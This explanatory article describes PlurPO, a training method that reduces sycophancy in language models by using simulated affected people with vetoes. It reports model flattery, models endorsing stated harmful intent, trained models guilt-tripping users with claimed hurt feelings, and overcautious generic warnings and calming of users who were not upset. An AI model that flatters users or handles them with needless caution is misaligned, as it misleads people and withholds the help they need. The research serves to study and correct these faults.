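Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that assistants side with users partly because training considers only the user. Their method, pluralistic preference optimisation (PlurPO), adds the other people affected, or rather a model's impression of them. It works in five steps:

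1. A frozen copy of the model reads a user's message and lists the people the advice could affect, then keeps the three most relevant. One user asked whether they could have AI write their reviews of conference papers. The model thought of ten people, including the user's parents, and kept the papers' authors, the official overseeing the reviews and the user's partner.
2. The model being trained writes ten replies. Left to itself it would nearly always side with the user, so it writes some of them from the viewpoint of one of the other people.
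3. The frozen copy labels each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then plays each of the three people, and the user, and accepts or vetoes the reply on their behalf.
4. Any reply that everyone accepts becomes the preferred one in a pair with a reply that at least one person vetoed.
5. The model trains on these pairs, and the researchers repeat the process twice.

The researchers chose vetoes over votes so that a majority couldn't override one person's serious objection. The winning reply has to be acceptable to everyone, but it doesn't have to be anyone's favorite.

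The training step uses a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO can favour the preferred reply over the rejected one while making both less probable. The variant adds a term that rewards the model for making the preferred reply probable in its own right:

loss = −ln σ(β × (change for preferred reply − change for rejected reply)) − α × ln(probability of preferred reply) ÷ its length

Each "change" is ln(new probability ÷ original probability), and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which is the Bradley-Terry formula written for a difference in scores. Training minimizes the loss. On the data used for tuning, human advisers endorsed the user in 53% of the replies that took a clear side. The trained model did so in 80% with the weight α at 0, which is ordinary DPO, and in 57% with α at 0.5, the value the researchers chose.

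They tested PlurPO on four small open models, with these average results:

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | Gap between the model's and people's rate of endorsing the user | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Statements of harmful intent | Model endorses the user | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Quarrels where Reddit blamed the writer | Model clears the writer | 75.0% | 34.1% |
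| Quarrels told from both sides | Model clears both people | 62.9% | 26.6% |

Lower numbers are better in every row. Simple instructions such as "Be critical" helped less, and training on pairs derived from human advisers' replies didn't help with requests for advice. After that training, the model endorsed users in 89% of its clear-cut replies, up from 83%.

PlurPO needs many replies and verdicts for every message, but the resulting pairs can be reused. Training Qwen3-32B on pairs made with the much smaller Qwen3-8B produced the least sycophantic version of the larger model on all four tests. OLMo had picked up sycophancy from another model's data in a similar way, so anyone reusing such pairs should check what other traits they transfer.

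### More criticism, not less praise

The endorsement rates in the first two rows leave out every reply that took no explicit side, and that was most of them. Combining the published figures for Qwen3-8B gives the approximate number of replies of each kind per 1,000:

| Test | Explicitly endorses | Explicitly criticises | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, before | 95 | 20 | 885 |
| Advice, after | 138 | 144 | 718 |
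| Harmful intent, before | 82 | 75 | 843 |
| Harmful intent, after | 24 | 831 | 145 |

On ordinary requests for advice, PlurPO made the model endorse people somewhat more often and criticise them seven times as often. That may well be an improvement, since an adviser who never tells people they're wrong isn't much use. But anyone who reads that the endorsement rate fell from 83% to 49% will probably conclude, wrongly, that the model endorsed people less often.

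The researchers also trained a separate model for each test. The model that criticised 83% of people who stated a harmful intention was trained only on such people, so it could have done nearly as well by learning to criticise everyone. The results for advice and Reddit quarrels are therefore better evidence that PlurPO teaches a model to tell when criticism is warranted.

### Why neutrality didn't help

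Training an assistant to take no side may not be safer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried this, by making the neutral reply the preferred one in each pair. The resulting model took an explicit side on only 0.6% of the statements of harmful intent, but it comforted people and accepted their account significantly more often than PlurPO did.

One user wrote that they didn't really love their girlfriend and had cheated on her the previous weekend. The neutral model's reply expressed sympathy for the user but didn't mention the girlfriend. It told them "Your feelings are valid" and that the situation didn't define their worth.

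This is because the judge used in training to pick out neutral replies checked only whether a reply approved of what the user had done. Sympathy and accepting the user's description of events don't count as approval, so a reply could be classed as neutral no matter how soothing it was. Users may still take such replies as approval, because people expect an AI to tell them if they are in the wrong, and Cheng and colleagues had found that readers tended to take neutral replies as approving.

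(The example is a confession, not a plan to hurt anyone, which suggests that the "harmful intent" test is broader than its name.)

### The costs of pushing back

PlurPO was meant to protect other people, but as a side effect, some trained models began to answer as though they were one of the people in the story and described their own hurt feelings. This happened in 27% of replies to the statements of harmful intent. An assistant that claims the user has hurt it is close to guilt-tripping. An extra round of training cut the figure to 5%.

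The model also criticised more people whom Reddit readers had judged not at fault. It still had the best balance of errors among the methods compared. On the quarrels told from both sides, it blamed both people about as often as it cleared both. But unfair criticism may be worse than unearned praise for someone who did nothing wrong.

More training makes this worse. On requests for advice, the endorsement rate fell from 83% after the first round to 70% after the second and 45% after the third, which is below the human rate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect it would keep falling with more training, because acceptability to imaginary stakeholders is only a stand-in for good advice. So although PlurPO needs no human labels during training, deciding when to stop still requires knowing roughly how often people endorse each other.

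The veto could also block advice that someone badly needs. Suppose a woman writes that her partner controls her money and has hit her, and asks whether she should leave. The advice clearly affects her partner, and if the model plays him convincingly, the simulated partner may veto any reply that supports her. The researchers intend the veto to protect people from harm, not to enforce their wishes, but a small model has to tell the two apart from one person's account. They acknowledge that the simulated people may reflect stereotypes.

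### Warmth and accuracy

Training an assistant to be warm, so that it disagrees with people kindly, can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained several models to reply more warmly and compared them with the originals. The warmer models made more factual errors and agreed with more of users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Models trained to sound colder mostly kept their accuracy, so retraining alone doesn't explain the extra errors.

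The people most likely to want a gentle reply were therefore the most likely to get an incorrect answer. A plausible explanation is that warmth and agreement go together in the human writing that models learn from. People comforting a friend rarely correct a wrong date, and a model that learns to sound like them may also learn to leave errors uncorrected.

OpenAI has been moving the other way. On the day it published the new Model Spec, it also made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to signed-out users and those on the free and Go plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has gone too far in the Spec itself. OpenAI removed passages on kindness and on loving humanity as "style guidance", and he objects that loving humanity isn't a style.

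### One fault or several

Some of this evidence suggests that flattery and condescension are opposite ends of one scale, from overrating the user to underrating them, so a developer who reduces one must accept more of the other. PlurPO cut sycophancy by adding criticism, some of which sounds like a lecture. The response to the user who had cheated included "Cheating is a betrayal of trust", which they presumably knew, since they had brought up the cheating as something to be honest about.

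Caution seems to have the same effect. An assistant that treats every user as possibly in danger will often be wrong, and most people don't like being handled. GPT-5.2's tendency to calm people who weren't upset fits this pattern, though OpenAI hasn't said that safety training caused it. The rule on imminent harm is a clearer case because it required generic advice regardless of what the user needed or could cope with.

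But the lease reply is hard to place on a single scale, because it both flatters the baker for "taking an interest" and doubts that she can read a bill. Praise for something easy is condescending, so removing it would reduce both the flattery and the condescension. Tone is also separate from agreement. An assistant can be friendly and still say "I think you owe her an apology", and the approving replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did as much harm when they sounded machine-like as when they were warm.

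An assistant can likewise warn someone plainly about a dangerous drug combination without belittling them. Good doctors and teachers give respectful warnings every day, and nothing in the training formula prevents this. If raters consistently prefer replies that are both accurate and respectful, training will favor those replies.

The faults seem to be separate in that a single reply can avoid one without committing another, but training so far seems to have traded one for another. This is probably because each method scores one thing and leaves the others free to change. PlurPO's simulated people, for example, judge only whether a reply endorses the user or pushes back, not how it is worded, so a gentle "I'd apologise" and a sneering one pass or fail together. A second question about tone would be fairly easy to add, and people who had actually been in the wrong could answer it.
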